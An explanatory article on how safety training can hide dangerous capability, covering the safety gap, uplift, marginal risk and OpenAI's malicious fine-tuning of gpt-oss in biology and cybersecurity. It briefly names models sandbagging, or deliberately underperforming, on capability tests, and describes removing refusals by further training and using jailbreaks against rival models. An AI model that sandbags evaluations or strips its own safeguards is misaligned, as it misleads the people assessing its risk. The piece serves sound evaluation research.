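# Whether safety training hides dangerous capability that stripping reveals

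## What a low score on a dangerous-capability test can mean

A dangerous-capability test measures how well an AI model does work that could contribute to severe harm, such as planning a biological attack or breaking into a computer network. Developers run these tests before they release a language model, and a low score counts in favour of release. But a low score is hard to interpret, because most released models have learned to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses to answer a question scores no higher than one that doesn't know the answer. If someone later removes the refusals, the model that was refusing becomes more dangerous, while the one that lacked the knowledge stays roughly the same.

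### How a model comes to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the several stages of training a language model. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. What the model learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one node of its neural network acts on another. The model can learn a fair amount about pathogens and how software fails, unless the developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data, a practice called data filtering.

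Fine-tuning trains the finished model a little further on a smaller, chosen body of material, to fit it for a task or change how it behaves. Safety training happens at this stage and teaches the model to refuse or deflect harmful requests. It adjusts the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, but it can change how the model responds to a request without erasing that knowledge.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on their own machines and train them further, and the developers cannot recall the copies. Further training can undo safety training, and it can also add skills.

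Companies that keep their weights private can also add system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous inputs and outputs, account monitoring, and limits on who gets access. These safeguards leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads a model's weights gets it without them. Anthropic, for example, sells one model in two configurations. According to its *Claude Fable 5* system card, Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant ones lifted.

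A refusal by the model and a block by the provider can look identical to the user, since neither gives an answer. A tester has to distinguish them, because a provider block reveals nothing about what the model would have written. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity test for AI agents, therefore counts the two separately.

### Will not, or cannot

Refusal and ability vary independently. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, tested four commercial models from 2024 on chemistry. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions and willingness with 39 dangerous open-ended questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied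 about as rarely as o1 but scored only 45% on knowledge. Judged by refusals alone, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro would seem similarly safe, but o1 would be the greater concern if both were stripped of their safety training.

A later audit of 32 models supports this. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports a partial rank correlation of 0.82 between a model's ability to generate valid biological sequences and its rate of harmful output, even after controlling for how often it refused, so a refusal rate is a poor substitute for a capability measurement.

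A low score can also mean that the model lacks the capability, and refusals can hide this too. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign without human help. The released model refused. A version without the refusals performed well below the level an autonomous operation would need. In this case the refusals hid no working capability, but testing only the released model could not have shown that.

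A model may also score low because it sandbags, meaning that it performs below its ability on a test, or because it gives a half-hearted answer that no grader would label a refusal. To check for this, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. A low score may also result from weak elicitation, meaning that the testers did too little to draw out the model's ability through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. Because weak elicitation makes any model look safer, Bowen and colleagues advise treating test results as lower bounds on capability.

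### The versions that testers compare

Testers run the same test on several versions of a model to find out which explanation holds. The safeguarded model is the version the public gets. It has safety training and, where a company hosts it, system-level safeguards.

A helpful-only model is a version that does not refuse requests, usually one the developer makes for internal testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several helpful-only snapshots taken during training. Bowen and colleagues point out that there may never have been an earlier draft of the product from before it learned to refuse. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, and in that case they have to build the helpful-only model specially.

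A stripped model is a released model whose refusals someone has removed by changing its weights. If the weights are open, outsiders can do this without the developer's consent, so an attacker would most plausibly have the stripped version.

For the last version, researchers remove the refusals and also train the model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, often with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning, or MFT. The best-known example is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which applies it to the company's gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) justifies the method on the grounds that a test of an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it.

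### Splitting the difference

If the safeguarded model scores low and the maliciously fine-tuned one scores high, the difference can reflect up to three effects. Refusals may have hidden some of the safeguarded model's performance, the new training or tools may have added some, and the alteration may have damaged the model and lowered the fine-tuned model's score.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a safeguarded model refuses 60 and gets half of the remaining 40 right.

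| Version (invented figures) | Refused | Right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded | 60 | 20 | 20% |
| Refusals removed, nothing added | 0 | 48 | 48% |
| Refusals removed, then trained in the domain | 0 | 55 | 55% |

The model scored 20 with its safeguards, 48 without them, and 55 after further training. Refusals therefore hid 28 points. This difference between the same model's scores with and without safeguards is called the safety gap. The 7 points added by training aren't part of the gap, because the safeguarded model never had that skill.

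Without the middle row, the table would show only a rise of 35 points, and a reader couldn't tell whether the model was already dangerous at release, with its score hiding this, or whether the testers made it dangerous. The difference matters for judging what an attacker could do. Anyone who removes the refusals gets 28 of those points at once. The other 7 require suitable training data, skill and computing time, at least until somebody who has those things shares the result.

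The middle version is a useful comparison only if it differs from the safeguarded one in a single respect, so both need the same questions, tools and number of attempts. If only the middle version has a web browser, any improvement that comes from the browser will look like concealed ability. The order of work also matters. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research which found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. A tester who trains the safeguarded model directly in a domain may therefore weaken its refusals and mistake the effect for new skill.

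Damage from the alteration is harder to see. In the invented example, the model got half of its answers right before the alteration, so a score of 50% might have been expected afterwards instead of 48%. The shortfall may mean that the refused questions were slightly harder or that the alteration hurt the model. The 40 questions that the model had answered all along can help show which. If it got 20 of them right before and 18 after, the alteration lowered the score by at least 2 points. The formerly refused questions then added 30 points, so the net gain of 28 understates what the refusals concealed.

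Removing a model's refusals can make its answers worse. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned open models to stop refusing, the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. A second removal method left quality about the same, so the size of the loss depends on the method. *Willing but Unable* (2026), a study of code-writing models, therefore separately measures how often a model refuses, whether removing the refusals breaks it, and what it can do afterwards.

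The way refusals are counted can also make the gap disappear. The table treats a refusal as a wrong answer. *BioSecBench-Refusal* leaves refused runs out of the pass rate, which makes sense for measuring the quality of the answers a model does give. Under that rule, the invented safeguarded model scores 20 out of 40, or 50%, and removing its refusals appears to lower its score by 2 points. Two reports on the same model could publish scores of 20% and 50%, and both be correct.

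### Why a harmless test may show no gap

Many dangerous-capability tests are proxy evaluations, which use harmless questions to test a skill that the dangerous task would also need. A direct test would use realistic requests from would-be attackers, together with correct expert answers, but Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such collection and note that publishing one could be a security risk. A common proxy evaluation is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

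Models rarely refuse multiple-choice questions like those in WMDP. With few refusals to remove, the stripped model scores about the same as the safeguarded one, even if the safeguarded model refuses every request from a real attacker. Dombrowski and colleagues found that accuracy on WMDP barely changed when they removed safeguards. Their scoring method made a small difference even more likely, because they took the answer letter the model rated most probable and so recorded an answer even when the model was about to refuse.

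Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to measure knowledge and willingness separately and then combine them. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its accuracy on the harmless questions by its rate of compliance with openly dangerous ones. The invented model fits this formula: it complies 40% of the time and is right in half of those cases, and 0.4 times 0.5 gives the 20% in the table. The formula assumes that accuracy carries over from the harmless questions to the dangerous ones. If a model is worse at the dangerous ones, the product overstates what it can do, as they acknowledge.

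A proxy test that models don't refuse has the advantage that a safeguarded model's score is already a fair measure of what the weights contain. Bowen and colleagues used such scores as a lower bound for models whose helpful-only versions they could not obtain. A low score is some evidence of inability if the model answers the questions, but it is evidence of little besides refusal if the model refuses them.

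### Safety gap, uplift and marginal risk

The safety gap is the difference between a model and its stripped version. An attacker, however, compares the stripped model with other available tools, such as search engines, textbooks and other models. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with those other tools. Researchers usually measure it by giving one group of people the model and another group only the internet.

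Anthropic ran a trial of this kind on planning how to acquire a bioweapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had access to Claude with its safeguards removed. The trial had no group using the safeguarded model and did not need one for this purpose.

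A model can have a large safety gap and give little uplift, or have no gap and give a lot. Suppose people score 45% on some task using the internet and 50% using the stripped version of the invented model, whose gap was 28 points. The uplift is 5 points. A model that was never taught to refuse has a safety gap of zero by definition, but it might still raise a novice's score from 10% to 50%. A large gap shows that the safeguards were holding something back, but not whether an attacker could have found it elsewhere.

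Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond that of the models and tools already available. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for assessing it and judged that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models. A capability score covers only part of such an assessment. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps, which also cover who the attacker is, the risk and defences that exist without open models, and how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.

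The result depends heavily on the baseline. If another open-weight model, once stripped, would already bring the same people to 49%, the new release adds only one point, even though its uplift over the internet is still 5 points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with other models as useful but calls it a "slippery slope" to make each open release depend on earlier ones. Each release in a series can add a point, pass the test, and raise the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues likewise object that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one.

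The figure for a single model can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing an open-weight release with existing tools, but says that a comparison made on the day of release cannot determine how much harm will follow, partly because others can keep fine-tuning the model.

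## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss in biology

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, text-only models that anyone could download and alter. The same day, it published a study in which Wallace and colleagues tried to train the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The training made a much bigger difference in biology, where they tested three versions of the model: one that still refused, one with its refusals removed, and one with its refusals removed and training in biology added. Comparing the three can show roughly how much capability the refusals had hidden and how much the training added.

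OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss could reach High capability in biology, which it defines as giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. In July 2025 the company had started to treat ChatGPT agent, one of its hosted products, as High in biology, but it had judged o3, an earlier reasoning model, to be below that level. A downloadable model about as strong as o3 might therefore not have been far below the High threshold.

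### The attacker and the training

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect harmful training data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards whatever scores well. The attacker cannot train a model of this quality from scratch, since someone who could would gain little from downloading one for free.

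The budgets those two kinds of attacker need are closer than they might seem. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run for the larger model at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The assumption that the attacker can't build such a model therefore depends more on the attacker lacking know-how than on lacking money.

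The simulated attacker was in one respect stronger than most real ones would be, because Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss with the internal system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They also ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting throughout. They still didn't expect a dramatic change in general ability, because the model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, but they did expect gains in particular areas.

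To remove the refusals, OpenAI ran an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%. The model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which is evidence that the extra training did little damage to its abilities. But GPQA is multiple choice, and the losses Dombrowski and colleagues found after fine-tuning were in written answers, so a stable GPQA score can't rule out damage to the long written answers that matter most here.

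OpenAI's biology training combined web browsing with expert data. The released gpt-oss could already use a browser, but OpenAI trained it to browse better because the company's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on biological risk tests. The data came from public biology question sets, OpenAI's own collections, and material built with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. In early experiments, the model lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, so OpenAI made a training set for that skill by having o3 insert errors into existing protocols.

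The biology run trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and to get better at biology at the same time. It started from a near-final version of the model that still refused, and the training mix included the material for removing refusals. On one test the model's score rose from about zero to above the level of human experts over the run, but that rise alone can't show how much came from compliance and how much from new skill. To separate the two, Wallace and colleagues had another version of gpt-oss that had lost its refusals but received no biology training. This version corresponds to the middle row of the invented example in the previous section.

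The fine-tuning may not have reached the true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and covered the relevant skills incompletely, and that they gave the model only basic tools. More elaborate software can help a model keep track of a long task or hand parts of it to other models, and specialised programs might also have helped. The researchers did test whether more computing time at the point of answering would help. They had several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and took the most popular answer, but the score did not improve. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the fine-tuning method but did not assess the merits of releasing the weights.

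For a novice, however, the result may be an overestimate. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the training data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. The fully trained model is therefore closer to what a capable group could build, and perhaps pass on, than to what an untrained person could make alone.

### The four tests and the people behind the baselines

Gryphon Free Response comes closest to the requests a real attacker might make. Its long-form questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to release. OpenAI wrote the questions and detailed marking schemes with Gryphon Scientific. It used another language model to mark the answers, after comparing that model's marks with a biosecurity expert's. Human experts score about 20%.

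OpenAI had worked with Gryphon Scientific on similar questions before gpt-oss. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer biological threat questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version of GPT-4o trained to respond without refusing. For gpt-oss, OpenAI also trained the model to increase its dangerous capability in biology.

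ProtocolQA tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from a set by FutureHouse, a research organisation, and made them harder by requiring short written answers. Each question gives a common published protocol containing a serious mistake and describes the failed result. The model has to explain how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience supplied the human baseline. Wallace and colleagues give it as 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. In the model card, OpenAI calls the same 54% a consensus score and gives the median expert's score as 42%. The two descriptions of the 54% can't both be exact, but the 42% is a useful second baseline because it is closer to what an ordinary specialist achieves.

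The Tacit Knowledge test, also built with Gryphon Scientific, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is rarely written down, such as what people could learn only by trying a procedure or only by tracking down a paper's authors. OpenAI has never published the questions, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. The main baseline is 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Pooling answers removes many individual mistakes, and a single expert at the 80th percentile scored only 63%. A model that scores between 63% and 80% therefore does better than most individual experts but worse than a panel of them.

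For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write out protocols they had personally used and nobody could find online. If a protocol derived from a publication, they had to change at least several steps. For each protocol, they then wrote three questions about errors in carrying it out. OpenAI received more than 100 protocols and kept 52 after a quality check. Twelve other PhD scientists answered one question per protocol, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%, or about 19 questions out of 52.

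That last baseline is the 80th percentile of only 12 scientists, which lies near the third-best score, so one unusually good or bad participant could move it. The test also has only 52 questions. For a model that gets 30% of them right, the usual 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way. Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise, but a difference of two or three points between versions of gpt-oss would still mean little.

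### Scores before and after

The table places the three versions of gpt-oss against the human baselines.

| Test | Human baseline | With refusals | Refusals removed | Also trained in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20% (experts) | about 0%, because it refuses | produces relevant information on all five stages | above 20% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% (strong expert or consensus), 42% (median expert) | below 42% | below 42% | below 42% |
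| Tacit Knowledge | 80% (consensus), 63% (80th percentile) | between 63% and 80% | between 63% and 80% | between 63% and 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below 36.4% | below 36.4% | below 36.4% |

Wallace and colleagues tested the near-final version of gpt-oss, while OpenAI tested the release version for the model card, so the two sets of results are likely to differ slightly.

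Gryphon Free Response is the only evaluation where the score rose past a human baseline. The version with refusals scored zero, and the version trained in biology scored above 20%. Much of this gain almost certainly came from capability already in the released weights. OpenAI reports that all the helpful-only variants of gpt-oss, including the one without biology training, seemed able to put together relevant information on all five stages. Someone who only removed the refusals would already get substantive answers where the released model gave none.

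The expert baseline of 20% makes this result sound more alarming than it should. Gryphon Free Response gives credit for covering the points in a marking scheme, and language models are good at writing long answers that cover many points. On the two tests that involve diagnosing a failed experiment, even the fully trained model did worse than strong experts. The hidden ability was mainly to gather and explain information, which is much weaker evidence about whether a novice with the model could make an experiment work.

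ProtocolQA results are much easier to interpret because OpenAI checked that the model never refused a question. If the version without refusals scored differently from the released one, the difference would have to be either noise or damage from the alteration. Any gain in the fully trained version would come from the biology training and the browser. Every version stayed below the median expert's 42%, even after the team built training data specifically to improve this skill. On this test, low scores do seem to reflect inability, at least with the tools and data OpenAI tried.

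On Tacit Knowledge, all three versions scored between 63% and 80%. Training, browsing and the removal of refusals could therefore have added at most 17 points together, and Wallace and colleagues report no substantial refusals on this test. The downloadable model, with its safety training intact, already outperformed an expert at the 80th percentile, so its ability was visible before anyone altered it. The biology training may have inflated the final score, because the training mix included a set on tacit knowledge that OpenAI had also built with Gryphon Scientific. Practice on similar material can raise a test score by more than it raises the underlying skill.

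The TroubleshootingBench results show the same lack of hidden capability, though scores were lower. Wallace and colleagues found that the original gpt-oss and the fully fine-tuned version both did significantly better than the other open-weight models they tested, so the lead didn't depend on malicious fine-tuning. But neither version reached 36.4%.

### What the missing refusals mean

ProtocolQA, Tacit Knowledge and TroubleshootingBench show almost no safety gap because their questions, like WMDP's, are harmless. The gap for the same laboratory skills might be large if a user stated a harmful purpose, since the model always refused the openly dangerous questions in Gryphon Free Response.

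A person who asks why an experiment failed, and doesn't mention a harmful purpose, can get the answer from the released model without removing its safety training. Refusals are poor protection when the same help is useful for both legitimate and harmful work, because nothing in the question distinguishes the two. The main limit on an attacker using gpt-oss for troubleshooting was that the model wasn't very good at it.

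The Gryphon result also explains an apparent contradiction in the paper. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals. But removing refusals can't have raised a score much on a test where the model hardly refused. The claim makes sense only if the jump on Gryphon Free Response accounts for a large share of the total improvement. On the other three tests, any real gain must have come mostly from browsing or from the biology data.

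Browsing is hard to classify as either hidden ability, in the sense of the safety gap, or entirely new ability. Refusals never stopped the released model from using a browser, and OpenAI had taught gpt-oss to browse before release. Part of the gain comes from connecting a tool that any user could connect. The malicious fine-tuning accounts only for the improvement in how well the model searches and uses what it finds.

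Browsing could also let the model find some test answers online, which would make it look more dangerous than it was. For ProtocolQA and a virology test, OpenAI blocked a list of websites, filtered their pages out of the search results, and used a classifier to flag suspicious sessions for human review. TroubleshootingBench avoids most of this problem because its protocols are not online.

If removing refusals and adding browsing explain most of the gain, then the expert data, the most expensive part of the exercise, achieved the least. An attacker with far less than a seven-figure budget could therefore plausibly get most of the measured increase, though probably without the improved browsing skill. Browsers are ordinary tools, and Wallace and colleagues point out that people have published "uncensored" versions of many earlier open models, so an attacker may not need to remove the refusals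 personally. The failure to reach expert level at troubleshooting also suggests that spending more in the same way would not have helped much, though better data or tools might have.

### How it compared with o3

A maliciously fine-tuned model's score indicates little about High capability without a baseline, so Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3. They treat it as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get out of the hosted o3 through jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to bypass its safeguards, or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Using the released o3 would have been unfair to gpt-oss, because refusals would have lowered o3's score on Gryphon Free Response.

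In the paper, the fully trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on all the other biology tests. In the model card, OpenAI ranks o3 first on Tacit Knowledge as well. The two models were about equal on that test, and the small discrepancy may come from the different versions of gpt-oss.

OpenAI reasoned that because o3 fell below High, a model weaker than o3 should too. The comparison is reasonable as far as the tests go, but it depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly and on the tests covering the abilities that matter. Wallace and colleagues concede that most of their tests are harmless proxies for key steps and that gpt-oss's standing varies with the test. They also accept that features other than test scores, such as how easily people can fine-tune a model, might affect the risk it adds. gpt-oss and o3 do differ in ease of fine-tuning, since outsiders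 can alter gpt-oss indefinitely.

### How it compared with other open models

The comparison with o3 concerns how dangerous gpt-oss could become, but marginal risk depends on what attackers could already download in the summer of 2025. Wallace and colleagues tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI added the last two when they came out partway through the work.

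The fully trained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the group, but usually not by much. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA. On Gryphon Free Response, all three rivals scored within the margin of error of gpt-oss. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss had a larger, statistically significant lead.

The rival models also refused, so to get that last result the team used jailbreaks and repeated sampling, discarding refusals until they had answers to mark. Several downloadable models, including gpt-oss, therefore had refusals that hid about the same level of written knowledge on these questions. Comparing only the released models would have revealed very little of this. An attacker who stripped gpt-oss would have gained a lot over the released version but almost nothing over the alternatives.

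OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models in biology or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, and answers extracted with jailbreaks may be worse than those of a model trained to comply. Wallace and colleagues therefore say that they underestimate what the rivals could do at their worst. This makes their conclusion about marginal risk more cautious, because a rival that equals gpt-oss without special training might well surpass it with that training. But it also leaves open how dangerous the best open model of the time could have become, since fine-tuning might have improved DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 more than it improved gpt-oss.

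Wallace and colleagues also tested the released gpt-oss without its browser. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model scored at or near the same level. Since these tests mostly didn't trigger refusals and neither side had the advantage of extra training, this is a fair comparison of what the models' weights contained. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already freely available. That judgement contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

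### SecureBio's tests

Most of the tests so far were OpenAI's own or its adaptations of other people's. The company also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, on four automated tests:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers essential knowledge for working with a set of pathogens chosen by experts.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on common laboratory methods.
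- The Virology Capabilities Test, which Wallace and colleagues call Virology Troubleshooting, deals with problems in virology experiments. The original includes images, and experts average 22% on it. Gpt-oss can't read images, so every model took a text-only set of 101 questions.
- World-class Biology has 70 open questions that call for rare knowledge or difficult inferences, and a marking scheme for each.

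Averaged over the four tests, the fully trained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. This puts gpt-oss a little closer to o3 than OpenAI's own tests did. SecureBio also ran a wider assessment that included biological design tasks, challenges for AI agents and manual probing by experts. According to OpenAI, the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat DeepSeek R1 there but remained below o3 in overall reliability and depth. A model can match a stronger one on short questions and still do worse on longer work, where errors accumulate and an expert can ask follow-up questions.

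The lead of 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek R1 is the closest the biology results come to a numerical estimate of marginal risk, but it is shaky. OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and nobody had done the same for DeepSeek R1, so some of the lead may reflect the extra training. OpenAI also warns that the browsing set-up for DeepSeek R1 introduced uncertainty. To get another idea of how much browsing could help an open model, Wallace and colleagues tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that they believed ran on a version of DeepSeek R1, though they could not be sure what else Perplexity had changed.

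The figure also went out of date before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so neither was included in the four tests. OpenAI's own follow-up comparisons found both models competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on biosecurity tests. Although gpt-oss had not changed, its mid-project lead over the best open model had shrunk to rough parity by the end of the project.

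### Did filtering the training data matter?

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about hazardous biology. It used the filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful content from the pre-training data, including, in particular, hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. If those measures had worked well, removing the refusals would have revealed less.

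To test whether halving gpt-oss's biology data had an effect, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data the company had not cut in the same way. The two models perform similarly on general science and mathematics tests, so if the missing data mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse specifically in biology. The team first trained o4-mini against refusals in the same way, so that a difference in willingness wouldn't be mistaken for a difference in knowledge. The two models then scored similarly in biology, and gpt-oss was no weaker there than its general ability would predict.

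So the halving seems to have made little difference. The evidence is only moderately strong, because o4-mini and gpt-oss may differ in many ways besides their biology data, and another advantage of gpt-oss could have made up for any loss from the halving. A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice and change only the biology data, but that would be very expensive at this size.

The comparison shows little about the effect of removing hazardous material altogether, because a model may learn a fact perfectly well from the documents that remain after a dataset is halved. It also doesn't test the harmful-content filter, since the difference Wallace and colleagues identify between the two models is the reduction in biology data.

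OpenAI's researchers cautiously suggest that, because halving the biology data hurt gpt-oss's performance so little, an attacker might not gain much quickly from more pre-training on biology data. But they also list the lack of such pre-training among the study's limitations. Many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge about the world, and reinforcement learning is better at getting a model to use what it knows than at teaching it new facts. Restoring the documents that the filter had removed could, they say, have raised performance further. They did not test this, so the worst case they measured involves an attacker who fills those gaps in the model's knowledge only with what the browser can find.

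## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss in cybersecurity

Wallace and colleagues also tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in cybersecurity, but they barely improved its performance. Removing its refusals did not change its test scores, and training it on hacking exercises raised its score on the hardest ones by so little that chance could explain it. No version did better than o3, which OpenAI had judged well below High capability in cybersecurity.

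High capability in biology concerns help for novices, but in cybersecurity Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove the bottlenecks that limit their operations. A coding assistant would not remove those bottlenecks, so the researchers tested whether gpt-oss could carry out whole tasks by itself.

### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

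In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program, website or encryption scheme. Whoever finds the flag solves the challenge. OpenAI took its challenges from public competitions, including Google's, and an in-house expert sorted most of them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. According to the model card, OpenAI required every collegiate and professional challenge to involve at least two linked steps and be more than a textbook example.

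The training set had 264 challenges, which were the high-school and collegiate ones and some without a level. Wallace and colleagues kept the professional challenges for the final test, so a higher score there would have to come from skill that carries over to new problems. Because a model trained too long on a few hundred challenges starts to learn their quirks, the researchers used Cybench, a public set of similar challenges, to decide when to stop training. They first removed the Cybench challenges that overlapped with their own.

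The model worked in an isolated computer system with a terminal and common security tools, and it could browse the web. Many people publish their solutions to competition challenges, so the team had o3 search a few times for every website that carried a solution or a challenge's source code, and blocked all the sites it found. They also blocked any page containing a challenge's flag or name, except for a few names that were generic security terms. They saw no cheating through the browser. Solutions may still have been in the models' pre-training data, so the scores of both gpt-oss and o3 may be somewhat too high.

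A cyber range is closer to a real intrusion. It is a simulated network in which the model receives a goal and has to find weaknesses and combine them in the right order. OpenAI used five:

- Online Retailer: move between several machines and exploit several weaknesses in a shopping website.
- Simple Privilege Escalation: find a misconfiguration in a small network and use it to gain a higher level of access.
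- Basic C2: set up remote control of an isolated machine despite restrictive network rules.
- Azure SSRF: obtain cloud credentials through a badly written web server, then use them to reach another machine.
- Taint Shared Content: link a series of weaknesses, none of which takes deep expertise.

OpenAI rated the Online Retailer range as medium difficulty and the other four ranges as easy. All five are simpler than a real company's network. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, but they expected a cybersecurity professional to solve every range and most of the capture-the-flag challenges.

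### What the training changed

On the professional challenges, the trained model scored 3 percentage points lower than o3 and slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, a gain within the margin of error. OpenAI did not report the trained model's score on the collegiate challenges because the model had practised on them. On those challenges, o3 scored highest and the unaltered release candidate of gpt-oss came second.

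The margin of error was, if anything, too narrow. Wallace and colleagues report 95% intervals, but the method they give runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of resampled scores, which covers only 90%. They also resampled the model's attempts at each challenge but not the challenges themselves, so the intervals don't account for the possibility that a different set of professional challenges would have suited one version better. Correcting either problem would make the small gain even harder to distinguish from zero. The gap to o3 is also small for such a noisy test, and OpenAI calls the two models' performance comparable in the model card.

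Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the ranges without hints. OpenAI also tested the models with hints, which gave a rough plan for reaching the goal. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", which implies some successes, but OpenAI reports that no model solved any range even with hints. The slight difference between the two versions of gpt-oss may explain part of the discrepancy.

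A test on which every model scores zero can't reveal a safety gap. The scoring gives no credit for partial progress, so fine-tuning could have made gpt-oss much better at the individual steps, and the score would have stayed at 0% as long as the model failed to link them. This is a serious limitation because a skilled team, the kind of attacker OpenAI was worried about, could supply a missing step itself. The zeros are good evidence that gpt-oss couldn't run even a simple attack alone, but weak evidence about how much it could speed up experts' work.

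### Why removing refusals made no difference

The released gpt-oss never refused these tests, so refusals could not have hidden any capability. As a baseline, OpenAI could use the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time, instead of the helpful-only version it had needed for a fair comparison in biology. Even if every refused attempt had succeeded, o3's success rate per attempt would have been only 0.7 percentage points higher.

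Capture-the-flag challenges are a legitimate hobby and a common way to teach security, so a model has little reason to refuse them. As with the harmless laboratory questions, gpt-oss might still refuse an openly malicious request, but an attacker may be able to avoid a refusal by presenting a real target as an exercise.

Browsing had been the other main source of improvement in biology, but it did little in cybersecurity. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing found useful information only 4% of the time, according to another model that classified the transcripts. The precautions against cheating may have contributed, because blocking a whole website to hide one solution also blocks any general advice on the site.

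Wallace and colleagues think the hacking exercises themselves added little because most of the failures they saw had little to do with hacking. The model misunderstood time limits, wasted time on slow commands, gave up on promising approaches too soon and sometimes guessed the flag. It also made mistakes in using its tools and failed to use the hints it got on the ranges. These are failures of general agentic skill, the ability to pursue a long task with tools and adjust when something goes wrong. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in this before release, so 264 more exercises were unlikely to change much.

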